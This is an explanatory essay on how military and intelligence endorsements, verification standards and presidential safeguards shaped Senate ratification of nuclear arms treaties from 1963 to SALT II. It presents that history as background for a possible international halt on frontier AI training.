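# Pentagon and intelligence endorsement in treaty ratification, and what it means for a halt on frontier AI

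## How military and intelligence advice enters a treaty vote

A US president may ratify a treaty only with the Senate's advice and consent, which requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Before voting on a treaty that limits weapons, senators ask the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, whether the country would remain safe under it. They also ask the US intelligence agencies, including the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whether they could detect cheating. Presidents have bargained for favorable answers since the first nuclear test ban in 1963. Senators would ask the same questions about an international halt on the most capable AI, and the military and intelligence agencies answering them now use such AI in their own work.

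In international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states, but the US uses the word more narrowly. The Congressional Research Service (2023), which does nonpartisan research for Congress, describes a US treaty as an agreement that the executive branch negotiates and signs, two thirds of the Senate approves, and the president then ratifies. Less than 7 percent of the country's international agreements since the World War II era have been made this way. Presidents can also make non-binding political commitments, which may not need a Senate vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The Senate has opposed bypassing the treaty process for arms control. When it approved New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, it stated that further arms reduction agreements could be made only through the treaty power.

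### From signature to the vote

After a treaty is signed, the president sends it to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes what can happen next. The committee can report the treaty to the full Senate, with or without a recommendation, or do nothing. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not expire when a Congress ends, so it can stay in committee for years. If the committee reports it, senators first consider the text, which they may amend, and then a resolution of ratification, to which they may attach conditions. They often skip the first stage by unanimous consent.

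The final vote on a treaty needs two thirds of the senators present, though amendments and conditions need only a simple majority. With all 100 senators present, a treaty needs 67 votes, and 34 opponents can stop it. One party rarely holds 67 seats, so a president has to win over some senators who distrust him. They are likely to give more weight to a general's opinion of the treaty than to a cabinet secretary's.

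START II, a US-Russian treaty of January 1993 that was to limit each side to 3,500 deployed strategic nuclear warheads, shows where military and intelligence officials give their advice. In the floor debate printed in the Congressional Record's *The START II Treaty* (1995), Senator Claiborne Pell listed the witnesses the Foreign Relations Committee had heard, including the secretaries of state and defense, Joint Chiefs chairman General John Shalikashvili, and two senior intelligence officials. The Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, heard separately from Lieutenant General Wesley Clark of the Joint Staff, which works for the chiefs. The Select Committee on Intelligence receives the classified assessments. Neither of these last two committees decides whether the treaty goes forward, but they influence the vote through their members. John Glenn, who sat on both, quoted Shalikashvili,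 Clark and the CIA's Douglas MacEachin on the Senate floor as his grounds for calling START II verifiable.

The three had given the Senate slightly different assessments. Clark saw "little chance that the Russians can engage in militarily significant cheating" and called the treaty effectively verifiable. Shalikashvili thought the procedures were good enough to catch any significant violation and also protected the United States from unnecessary intrusion by Russian inspectors. MacEachin was more guarded. He testified that the intelligence community doubted Russia could carry out a significant cheating programme, because the country's new openness made cheating "increasingly difficult" to conceal. Glenn noticed that "increasingly difficult" was weaker than "impossible" and concluded that the agencies would need money to keep watching.

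Senators delayed the vote on START II despite this support, because officers and analysts can give reasons to vote for a treaty but can't control the Senate's schedule. Senator John Kerry complained that the chairman of Foreign Relations had held the treaty for months to force through an unrelated plan for the country's diplomatic agencies. The committee finally approved it by 18 votes to 0 in December 1995. Then Strom Thurmond, who chaired Armed Services and favoured the treaty, refused to agree to a time limit on debate because of a quarrel with the White House over missile defense.

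### The chiefs as advisers

Endorsement by the chiefs or an intelligence agency is a custom, and none of these steps requires it. The Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and with those votes a president could lawfully ratify a treaty that every chief had opposed.

*Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2023), a chapter of the United States Code, makes all eight chiefs advisers. The chairman is the principal military adviser to the president, the National Security Council and the defense secretary. He outranks every other officer but may not exercise command over any of the armed forces. If another chief submits a dissenting opinion, the chairman must present it alongside his own advice. Any chief may also make recommendations to Congress about the Defense Department after telling the defense secretary.

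The president appoints the chairman, with the Senate's consent, and the chairman serves at the president's pleasure. Since 2025, the statute reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2026) has required a president who removes a chief early to notify Congress within five days and give a reason, but this requirement does not prevent the removal.

To counter that dependence, the Senate Armed Services Committee asks each nominee for chairman of the Joint Chiefs whether he will give his personal views when asked, even if they differ from the administration's. General Dan Caine agreed to do so in April 2025, in the hearing published as the committee's *To Consider the Nomination of Lieutenant General John D. Caine* (2026). He was a little more careful in his written answers, published in the committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General John Daniel Caine*, where he said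 he would "advise" the president and the defense secretary and "consult with" Congress.

The promise makes the chiefs' testimony worth having. A defense secretary who supports a treaty is stating the administration's position, while a chief could in principle disagree with it. That possibility also gives the chiefs bargaining power before they testify. In 1963 they used it to obtain safeguards, which are programmes the United States commits to at home so that it stays secure while bound by a treaty.

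### What the intelligence agencies are asked

Monitoring is the collection and analysis of evidence about what another country is doing, and intelligence agencies carry it out. Much of the evidence comes from national technical means, which are the monitoring country's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, and these work without the other side's cooperation. Verification is the policy judgement, based on monitoring, of whether the other country is complying. Politicians and officials make that judgement, and they can disagree even when they have the same data.

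In 1987, US agencies disagreed over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty that capped the size of underground nuclear tests. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA thought it had not, while the Joint Chiefs, the defense secretary's office and the arms control agency thought it had. The physicist David Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, describes the dispute in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The dispute was about geology. Rock at the Soviet test site carries seismic waves differently from rock in Nevada, so analysts apply a correction when they convert the size of a tremor into the size of an explosion. The correction then in use was much too low, which made Soviet tests look bigger than they were. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation, and his successor withdrew the charge in 1990 after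 on-site measurements. Hafemeister believes politics drove the 1987 finding, because it relieved pressure on Washington to join a complete test ban. He had taken a side in the dispute, but the later measurements supported that side.

Congress requires one verification report, and it comes from the secretary of state. Under the United States Code's *Verification of compliance*, the secretary must report the degree to which the United States can verify each arms control agreement it concludes. The report must assume that the other side will use every method of concealment that the agreement does not expressly prohibit. The leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee can request a similar report on a proposal still under negotiation. The law does not say how verifiable an agreement must be. Its opening words referred to agreements that could be "adequately" verified until Congress removed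 that word in 1999.

The intelligence community's most authoritative product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a written judgement, usually classified, that the agencies make jointly on one question. A senior official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee can request one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes the process as it stood in 2011. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, circulates terms of reference that set the questions. One or more analysts write a draft, and officials from all the agencies argue over it, sometimes at length. The agency heads then consider the text. An agency that still disagrees can have its view printed in the estimate, often as a footnote. The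 finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of both houses.

For a treaty, an estimate of this kind sets out how confidently the agencies could monitor each provision. That confidence depends on assumptions that a senator who reads only the headline can miss. Robert Joseph, a former official who had worked on earlier arms treaties, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 2010 that the agencies would be more confident about counting Russia's mobile missiles if Russia deployed them as expected than if it used deception that the treaty did not forbid. The National Institute for Public Policy has reprinted his testimony.

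Estimates can also be wrong. Agencies produced the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in about four weeks, and parts of it were badly inaccurate. A more basic limit for a treaty vote is that estimates cover only foreign developments and do not compare them with US forces. In late 1990, for example, intelligence assessments predicted that a war with Iraq would bring at least six months of fighting and many casualties. Several senior senators voted against the war largely for that reason, and the ground campaign then ended in days. A former Intelligence Committee staff member later blamed missing information, saying nobody had briefed the committee on what American forces could do, including their stealth aircraft. In a treaty debate, the chiefs provide that information about US forces.

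### Effective verification and the timing test

No monitoring system catches everything, so the Senate needed a standard for how much is enough, and the usual one is effective verification. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, defined it during the hearings on the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He testified that if the other side broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States would detect it "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side any benefit. Hafemeister records that Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition in 1992 and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security." Baker's addition deals with a country that cheats in small steps, each too minor to matter on its own.

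Nitze's wording tolerates some cheating. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in clear violation of the treaty that limited missile defenses, yet in Hafemeister's judgement the radar was of no military significance as a help in shooting down American missiles. What the definition does not tolerate is lateness. It amounts to a test of timing:

$$T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}} < T_{\text{breakout}}$$

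Breakout time is how long a country that starts violating a treaty needs to gain a significant advantage. The United States has to detect the violation and respond effectively in less time than that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would need 24 months of secret missile production to gain a significant advantage. If the intelligence agencies would take 9 months to notice and the Pentagon would take another 12 to respond, the total is 21 months and the treaty passes this test. If noticing took 18 months, the total would be 30 and the treaty would fail, even though the agencies would still have caught the cheating.

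Intelligence agencies can estimate detection time, and the chiefs can estimate response time. Estimating breakout time requires both, because it depends on foreign factories and on what it would take to gain an advantage over American forces. A government can shorten detection time by buying better satellites, shorten response time by keeping its own production lines ready, and lengthen breakout time by negotiating limits that leave the other side further from an advantage. Detection time should arguably include the time officials in Washington take to agree on what they have seen, which in the seismic dispute was far longer than the time needed to record the tremor.

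### Conditions

Senators who are nearly satisfied can ask for more in the resolution of ratification. Its conditions bind the president, while its declarations only express the Senate's intent. Neither normally reopens the negotiation, and Pell assured his colleagues that nothing attached to START II needed Russia's agreement. START II's first condition required a president who found a violation that threatened national security to report it to the Senate and seek an urgent high-level meeting with the violator. If the violation persisted, he had to ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued adherence.

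Even a binding condition can produce very little. When the Senate approved the first START treaty in 1992, it required the president to report within 180 days on past Soviet violations, past compliance, and the military significance of each. By Hafemeister's count, the report delivered in March 1993 had 11 pages on violations and 1.3 comparing them with compliance. Its title no longer mentioned military significance. Hafemeister was on the committee staff when the condition was drawn up, so his irritation is unsurprising, but the page counts support his complaint. Promises a president makes while he still needs votes may be worth more to a doubtful senator or general than reports due after the vote.

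### What a halt would cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the large-scale training that produces them. A halt here means an international agreement that prohibits governments and companies from training AI models more capable than a set level. Proposals differ on where to set that level and whether to define it by computing power or by something else. A halt would leave existing models in use, including those that armed forces and intelligence agencies run, and would allow narrower systems built for a single kind of task, such as reading medical scans. No such treaty is before the Senate, and it is unclear whether senators would treat a limit on training, much of which private companies do, as an arms limit that must come to them as a treaty.

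For each treaty from 1963 to 2010, was the endorsement of the chiefs and the intelligence agencies necessary, in that enough senators would have voted no without it to defeat the treaty? And was it sufficient, or did some treaties fail despite it? The first question is harder to answer, because a president who knows that the chiefs object has every reason to change the treaty, or offer them something in return for their support, before the Senate hears from them.

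## The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty: the chiefs' support in exchange for four safeguards

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear test explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The chiefs had argued against test bans all spring, but a week after the signing they supported this one and listed four domestic programmes they wanted in return.

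Public alarm about radioactive fallout from open-air explosions put a test ban on the agenda in the 1950s. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the talks then stalled over inspection. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites on Soviet territory. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered at most two or three visits a year, while President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five.

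### The objection to a comprehensive ban

The chiefs worried more about tests that would go undetected. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a memorandum opposing the draft treaty, which would have banned underground tests as well. Every detection network misses explosions below a certain size. The chiefs reasoned that Soviet scientists could secretly test below that threshold while the United States, bound by the treaty, could not. They thought small underground tests would be enough to develop components for tactical weapons and for warheads that shoot down incoming missiles. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union was well ahead in very large bombs. It had tested one of about 58 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), and a ban would stop the United States from catching up.

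In their argument about the threshold, the chiefs assumed that the United States would comply with a ban. They objected to any ban that did not let the United States legally test below the threshold, so they might have accepted one that did. But elsewhere in the memorandum they wrote that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could secure American superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology. Better inspection could not resolve that objection, because it applied to any halt in testing. The chiefs said they were not against a fully effective ban in principle, but it is difficult to imagine one that would have met both objections.

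McNamara thought the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one. He and Kennedy could overrule the chiefs within the administration but could not stop them from giving the Senate their own opinion.

### Six criteria for a limited ban

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests everywhere except underground. This largely met the April objection, because the United States could keep testing underground, where it had most trouble detecting other countries' tests. Kennedy prepared to send the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow. On 9 July he told McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the chiefs, that he did not mind who testified against a treaty once he had made his own case, but he feared that the chiefs would reach a formal verdict and that it would leak while Harriman was negotiating. "God we would be in a terrible shape", he said, on a tape described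 in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording on Nuclear Test Ban* (2007).

The chiefs drew up a verdict anyway, in a top secret paper dated the day after the Moscow talks opened. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they set six criteria for a ban that spared underground tests:

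- (a) Giving up all other tests must not significantly weaken the United States relative to the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union must not hold a militarily important lead in nuclear technology when the treaty is ratified.
- (b) Whatever the Soviet Union could learn from secret tests in the atmosphere, under water or in space must not significantly change the balance of strength.
- (c) The United States must test underground at a rate that keeps its nuclear technology advancing.
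- (d) It must stay ready to test in the atmosphere, in case the Soviet Union resumes such tests or the United States wants to withdraw.
- (e) It must accept reasonable evidence of a prohibited test as prima facie evidence of a violation, and be willing to withdraw because of it.
- (f) Withdrawal must be uncomplicated and quick.

Criteria (c), (d) and (e) are about how the United States itself would behave, so nothing Harriman negotiated in Moscow could have met them.

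The chiefs saw "reasonable doubt" that Khrushchev's offer met either (a) or (b). The United States would lose tests it still needed of very large bombs, missile defenses and how well its missile silos would survive an attack, while the Soviet Union had probably already learned much of this from its own atmospheric tests. The chiefs also thought the Soviet Union could cheat, and might get away with occasional explosions of up to 20 kilotons at high altitude over remote parts of the southern hemisphere, kiloton-sized tests under water, and an occasional very large test in space.

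They also doubted that a president could act on what the intelligence agencies found. Unless the cheating was flagrant, he would need American experts to agree that a violation had occurred, evidence he could show the world, and proof that the violation mattered enough to justify leaving the treaty while friendly governments urged him to overlook it. The agencies' 1987 quarrel over Soviet test yields showed how hard it can be to get experts to agree.

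The chiefs concluded that a treaty of this type would be "militarily disadvantageous", though they found it difficult to say by how much. They believed only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could put it in the national interest.

### How the chiefs changed their answer

That last phrase left room for a change of mind, and Taylor soon asked about the considerations it mentioned. On 27 July, two days after the negotiators initialled the text, he sent Secretary of State Dean Rusk a list of political questions (Taylor 1963, *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*). He wrote that the answers would have "an important bearing" on the position the chiefs took before the Senate. He asked how far the treaty would deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China, and why the Soviets wanted it now after refusing similar offers since 1959. He also asked whether it brought the United States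 any military advantage or the government would have to justify it on other grounds, and what would follow abroad if the United States rejected it at this stage.

The White House decided to wait for the chiefs' formal paper on the treaty. *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30* (Smith, 1963) records that decision, and that everyone at the meeting thought it important to give the Senate committees military views. McNamara was more active, going through the treaty with the chiefs point by point, for many hours a day over several days, according to a Pentagon press officer's memoir that the journalist I. F. Stone quotes in a May 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books.

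In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they had deliberately set aside their former positions, and they reduced their six criteria to four. First, the United States should accept no limits if the Soviet Union had, or could gain, a significant lead in an important area that Americans could not overcome under the treaty. Second, successful cheating must not seriously harm the military balance. Third, withdrawal must be uncomplicated. Fourth, if the treaty did not completely meet the first two conditions, it had to bring compensating advantages elsewhere.

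The condition about compensation was new as a criterion, and it allowed a treaty with military drawbacks to pass. The July demands for underground testing and for readiness to resume atmospheric tests were no longer criteria. The chiefs now treated them as "a closely related matter" and included them as safeguards at the end of the statement.

The chiefs' findings on the Soviet lead had changed little. They accepted that under the treaty the United States could not overtake the Soviet Union in very large weapons, while the Soviets could probably catch up in small ones by testing underground. Read literally, these findings fail the first criterion. The chiefs answered that they had not considered the largest weapons important in the past, and that the United States was clearly ahead overall in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war.

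The chiefs had changed their position more on cheating. They now thought tests in the atmosphere or under water had a fairly high chance of being detected, depending on their size, and judged the likely Soviet gains from cheating "a relatively minor factor", provided the safeguards were in place. They were satisfied with being able to withdraw on ninety days' notice. They also argued that a deeper division between Moscow and Beijing and a slower spread of nuclear weapons would together offset the technological losses.

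Four weeks earlier, the same officers had called much the same treaty militarily disadvantageous, and their August statement still listed the disadvantages. The two papers differ more in the weight they give the Soviet lead than in their estimates of its size. By August, three governments had signed the treaty, and the chiefs were also considering its political benefits and asking for safeguards in return for their support.

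### The four safeguards

The chiefs' most serious reservation concerned the Western public. They feared "euphoria", in which Americans and their allies would relax and stop paying for defense. The safeguards committed the country in advance to spending that a relaxed public might cut:

- (a) "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing underground nuclear test programs", to add to knowledge and improve weapons in every area of military significance;
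- (b) modern nuclear laboratories, with research programmes that would "attract, retain and insure the continued application" of scientists to nuclear work;
- (c) the facilities and resources "necessary to institute promptly nuclear tests in the atmosphere", if national security required them or the Soviet Union abrogated the treaty;
- (d) better capability, "within feasible and practical limits", to monitor the treaty, detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

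Better monitoring would shorten the time the United States needed to detect cheating, and readiness to test in the atmosphere would shorten the time it needed to respond. Underground testing and well-funded laboratories were meant mainly to keep American weapons improving even if the Soviet Union obeyed the treaty.

### What the chiefs told the Senate

McNamara told senators on 13 August that the chiefs agreed fully with the decision to seek the treaty, according to Real Time 1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*. His account was generous, since Taylor testified two days later that the treaty had military disadvantages, though they were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable", and set out the four safeguards. The press treated the endorsement as nearly decisive. On 18 August, the Democrat and Chronicle's *Quick Approval Seen For Test Ban Treaty* (1963) described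 the chiefs' backing as unanimous and expected overwhelming approval.

General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, reluctantly joined the other chiefs in recommending ratification because the government had already signed the treaty. When Senators Barry Goldwater and Strom Thurmond, both generals in the military reserves, questioned him, he said that if the treaty were still only a proposal, "I think I would recommend against it." *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*, an NZPA-Reuter news report, adds that the other three service chiefs had not considered whether they would have supported an unsigned treaty, but probably would have. LeMay still wanted a bomb of more than 50 megatons, which the Air Force had first requested in 1954. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles of the Strategic Air Command, was not one of the chiefs and opposed ratification outright in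 closed session.

LeMay's answer suggests that having the treaty signed before the chiefs gave their formal verdict won Kennedy the support of at least one of them. After the signing, a chief who objected would have been asking the Senate to repudiate the president's signature in front of the world, rather than advising against a proposal. Taylor's letter to Rusk shows that the chiefs were thinking about that consequence. Kennedy had wanted to avoid a formal military verdict during the Moscow talks, and the chiefs formally endorsed the treaty only afterwards.

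Intelligence officials were much less of an obstacle. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had favoured an atmospheric ban since 1959, and in July he told an unhappy former colleague that he could not now oppose one (McCone, 1963, *Memorandum for the Record*). The treaty was also easier for his agency to monitor than a comprehensive ban would have been, because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

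None of the chiefs told the Senate that the treaty would save money. When Senator Carl Curtis asked whether it would once the safeguards were in place, General Earle Wheeler of the Army said he expected the safeguards to add to an already sizable military budget. LeMay agreed that the budget would probably rise.

### Kennedy's letter and the vote

So far, military officers had only asked for the safeguards. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted a promise from someone with the power to carry them out, and his speech of 11 September in the Congressional Record describes how he got one. His office had some 40,000 letters, along with petitions against the treaty carrying 10,000 names. He trusted the chiefs, and asked where senators should turn on defense if not to men like Wheeler, but he had heard them express only a "hope" that the country would take certain steps. He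 drafted a resolution to calm the public, then put it aside. On 9 September he and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, met Kennedy for 45 minutes, and a letter containing the president's promise reached Dirksen by hand the next evening.

Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test*, gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four restated the safeguards: the United States would carry on underground testing "vigorously and diligently", with the money and staff it needed, stay ready to resume the prohibited tests, improve its detection facilities, and maintain strong weapons laboratories. The other four addressed senators' other concerns, including Soviet troops in Cuba, the status of East Germany, and former president Eisenhower's concern that the treaty might restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war.

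Kennedy's version is slightly softer than the chiefs' on underground tests. He dropped the word "aggressive" and said the programme would continue until a more comprehensive treaty became possible. Dirksen had pushed him to be firmer on atmospheric tests, and in the letter Kennedy reserved the right to resume them "forthwith" if the Soviet Union violated the treaty. The letter did not change the treaty, so Moscow had no say in it. It was a political promise, and Kennedy wrote it "in confidence" that Congress, which would have to supply the money, would support the policy.

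Curtis was unimpressed, and asked Dirksen on the floor whether a man who feared his house was on fire would do better to allay the fear or to find out whether the house was burning. Dirksen replied that a fire is a physical thing and easy to check. That was a weak answer to a good question, since the letter covered how the United States would protect itself but not whether the Soviet Union would keep its word. Dirksen acknowledged this when he said, "We must take a chance."

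The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. Approval required two-thirds, or 66 votes, so opponents needed 15 more to block it. Burr and Montford think the chiefs would have doomed the treaty by testifying against it. Medalia (2009), in the congressional report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, credits Kennedy's assurances with winning over Dirksen, and through him the Senate. Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, voted no even though the chiefs had endorsed the treaty. Their opposition would have given him a far stronger case to make to his colleagues.

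Some evidence suggests that the treaty did not need the chiefs' endorsement. Dirksen also gave reasons for supporting it that did not depend on them. His party's 1960 platform had called for an early agreement to end atmospheric tests, and 89 countries had already signed the treaty. Stone, who had little sympathy for the military, still thought it might well have mustered the third of the Senate needed to block ratification. The endorsement was probably necessary in 1963, though a margin of 15 votes leaves more doubt than a close vote would have.

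### What the safeguards cost

Stone complained that the safeguards stripped the treaty of its substance. He wrote that they proved "more significant than the treaty itself", and he compared them to a wary agreement between two bureaucratic powers, the military and the civilians. Some of the treaty's supporters had noticed the problem during the debate. Senator George McGovern remarked that a casual observer, hearing so many assurances, might think the Senate was approving the treaty to speed up the arms race.

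As evidence, Stone obtained test counts from the Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons. The commission had announced 98 US tests before the treaty and 210 from then until April 1970. He concluded that the country had conducted more than twice as many tests in seven years as in the previous eighteen.

The earlier figure looks far too low. The commission counted 126 Soviet tests before the treaty, which makes 224 for the two countries together. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958 alone, and more than 200 by the two superpowers in 1961 and 1962. These counts don't support the claim that American testing doubled. Testing still continued at a high rate after 1963, with about 30 announced US tests a year, all of them underground. The real number was probably higher, since the commission did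 not announce every test. Stone cites a search of seismic records from early 1964 that found 13 events at the Nevada test site in a period when the commission had announced five.

These tests also did more for American weapons than the chiefs had expected in July 1963, when they feared losing important work on missile defense and silo survival. Medalia quotes a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, as saying in 1971 that without the tests since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been a fraction as effective against defended targets. Stone thought these missiles made the nuclear balance less stable because each carried several warheads that could strike separate targets. Because testing continued, the treaty set the American military back less than the chiefs had predicted and slowed the arms race less than its supporters had hoped.

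The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests did not last as well. Underground testing had made such tests less important, and readiness was expensive. President Ford reduced the requirement to a "basic capability" in 1976, and in 1993 Congress banned spending even on that. Underground testing, by contrast, continued until 1992. A safeguard seems to last longer when an institution is using what it pays for. Presidents and senators revised the list of safeguards for later test ban treaties, including the comprehensive ban that the Senate rejected in 1999.

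Defenders of Kennedy's bargain usually argue that there would have been no treaty without the safeguards. Even Stone came close to conceding this when he wrote that the military "had the power and they exacted their price". The two sides still disagree about whether the treaty was worth having on those terms. The safeguards did not weaken its central rule, which ended open-air testing by the superpowers, although France and China continued for years. Burr and Montford call the end of superpower testing in the open air a significant public health success, and cite a tentative US government estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths. But the treaty did little to restrain the development of nuclear weapons.

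The safeguards' role in the growth of underground testing is less certain. Kennedy pointed out in his letter that such tests were already under way. McNamara told the Senate in August 1963 that the United States would go from more than 500 missiles to over 1,700 by 1966, a target that Stone dates to 1961, well before the chiefs asked for safeguards. Kennedy's administration probably already meant to do much of what he promised, so he gave up little by promising it.

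A memorandum from Taylor's files, the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, suggests that the safeguards might have made the Soviets reluctant to take the next step. Before the Moscow talks, US diplomats had discussed a limited ban with the Soviet ambassador. One idea was a tacit understanding that the United States would hold back on underground tests unless the Soviet Union overdid its own. The memorandum describes one record in which Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson had already told the Soviets this, and another in which he had only suggested that the United States could. If the first record was right, it reasons, the Soviets must have seen the safeguards as "a low blow".

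## SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1988: what intelligence agencies could monitor

The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, which would have been the hardest for intelligence agencies to monitor. SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, was much harder to monitor. It limited the characteristics of each side's long-range missiles as well as the number of missiles and bombers. The numerical limits came from a 1974 framework. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* summarizes that framework as allowing each country 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets.

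The Joint Chiefs endorsed SALT II, and in 1988 they endorsed the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. Both times their chairman told the Senate that the treaty was adequately verifiable. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 but never voted on SALT II. Intelligence agencies could monitor the INF Treaty better, but a lot else had changed in nine years, so the difference in monitoring may not explain the outcomes.

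### What the posts in Iran collected

A missile on a test flight radios measurements, called telemetry, back to its designers. Another country can record these signals if it has an antenna in the right place. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history published by the NSA, lists what American analysts hoped to learn from them, including a missile's range, its accuracy and how much weight it could lift.

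The CIA had two listening posts in northern Iran for this purpose. According to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*, it set up the first in the late 1950s at a hunting palace belonging to the Shah. The second opened in 1964, much closer than other American stations to the Soviet launch site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. From there the CIA could follow a missile early in its flight, at low altitude. A station in Alaska recorded the end of the same flights, when the warheads came down on the Kamchatka peninsula.

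Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) reported that the posts, working with satellites, gave the United States the length, diameter and launch weight of most new Soviet missiles. Under SALT II each country could introduce only one new type of intercontinental missile, and an existing type counted as new if its key characteristics changed by more than 5 percent. To enforce that rule, analysts had to measure a foreign missile to within a few percent, because they would miss a 7 percent change in weight if their estimate could be off by 10 percent.

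Telemetry also mattered for counting warheads. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the missile inside it, as the NSA's official history of the period points out. The negotiators therefore agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. So the United States had to watch the tests closely to know how to count the missiles in the silos.

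The Soviet Union could undermine this monitoring by encrypting its telemetry. In 1974 the NSA found the first evidence that the Soviets could do so, and in 1978 it saw them encrypt data from the last phase of a flight. *Aviation Week* reported in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* that they encrypted telemetry from one test of the very large SS-18 missile that December, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was in talks on the treaty. The NSA did not want American negotiators to raise the matter, because a complaint would reveal what the agency could intercept. The negotiators raised it anyway, and the treaty prohibited encryption "whenever such denial impedes verification".

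That wording still let the Soviets encrypt data unrelated to the treaty's limits, such as a missile's accuracy. A listener who could not read an encrypted signal would have trouble proving that it contained data related to those limits.

### Turner, Brown and the lost capability

The Iranian revolution closed both posts in early 1979, a few months before the signing. In April, Admiral Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in secret that the United States could not fully replace the posts until 1984. Senators who opposed the treaty leaked his testimony to the press. Jake Garn, a Republican from Utah, said that verifying SALT II had become impossible.

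Defense Secretary Harold Brown answered on 17 April, in a statement printed in The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). He agreed that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984, but estimated that the United States would need only about a year to regain enough capability to verify the treaty. He acknowledged that much of what the posts had collected concerned features the treaty would limit. The information at risk was mainly about new and modified missiles. Each would need about 20 test flights over several years, and American analysts would judge a missile on the whole series, so they could miss some flights and still catch a violation.

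Brown's argument depended on how long a new missile took to develop, which he told senators in July was about a decade. A one-year gap in coverage was short by comparison, and the Soviets would have had to conceal a test programme that continued long after the gap had closed. His argument was weaker for small modifications, which need fewer tests and which the 5 percent rule was supposed to catch.

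The two men agreed about the date of full recovery but differed over which date to give the senators and what to say about it. Burt (1979), in *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues*, reported that White House officials were annoyed with Turner for creating doubts about the treaty and for refusing to say whether the United States could verify it. Turner called that a "political question" and offered only to say how well his agencies could monitor each provision. His critics in the White House thought this too narrow a view of his job. It was the orthodox view, since verification is a judgement for policymakers, but it was inconvenient for a president who needed 67 votes. Some officials also complained that Turner had earlier vetoed money for satellites that could have replaced the stations.

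The administration tried to reassure the Senate by releasing secret data. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* described an April test of an SS-18 that American sensors had followed from Tyuratam to Kamchatka without the Iranian posts. This was good evidence that the United States could still detect and track a test, but weaker evidence on Senator John Glenn's concern, which was whether analysts could still measure the missile as precisely as before.

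Glenn, a Democrat and former astronaut, had spent hundreds of hours on verification, and other senators followed his lead. In the spring he planned to say in a speech that the loss of Iran had made the treaty much harder to verify. Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* reported that Carter was furious and telephoned him for half an hour, after which Glenn dropped the passage. But he hadn't changed his mind. In July he complained that Brown played down telemetry while the analysts called it key, and he considered asking the Senate to require advance notice of every Soviet test of an intercontinental missile, so that the Pentagon could have ships, planes and satellites in position. State Department aides thought Moscow would probably refuse.

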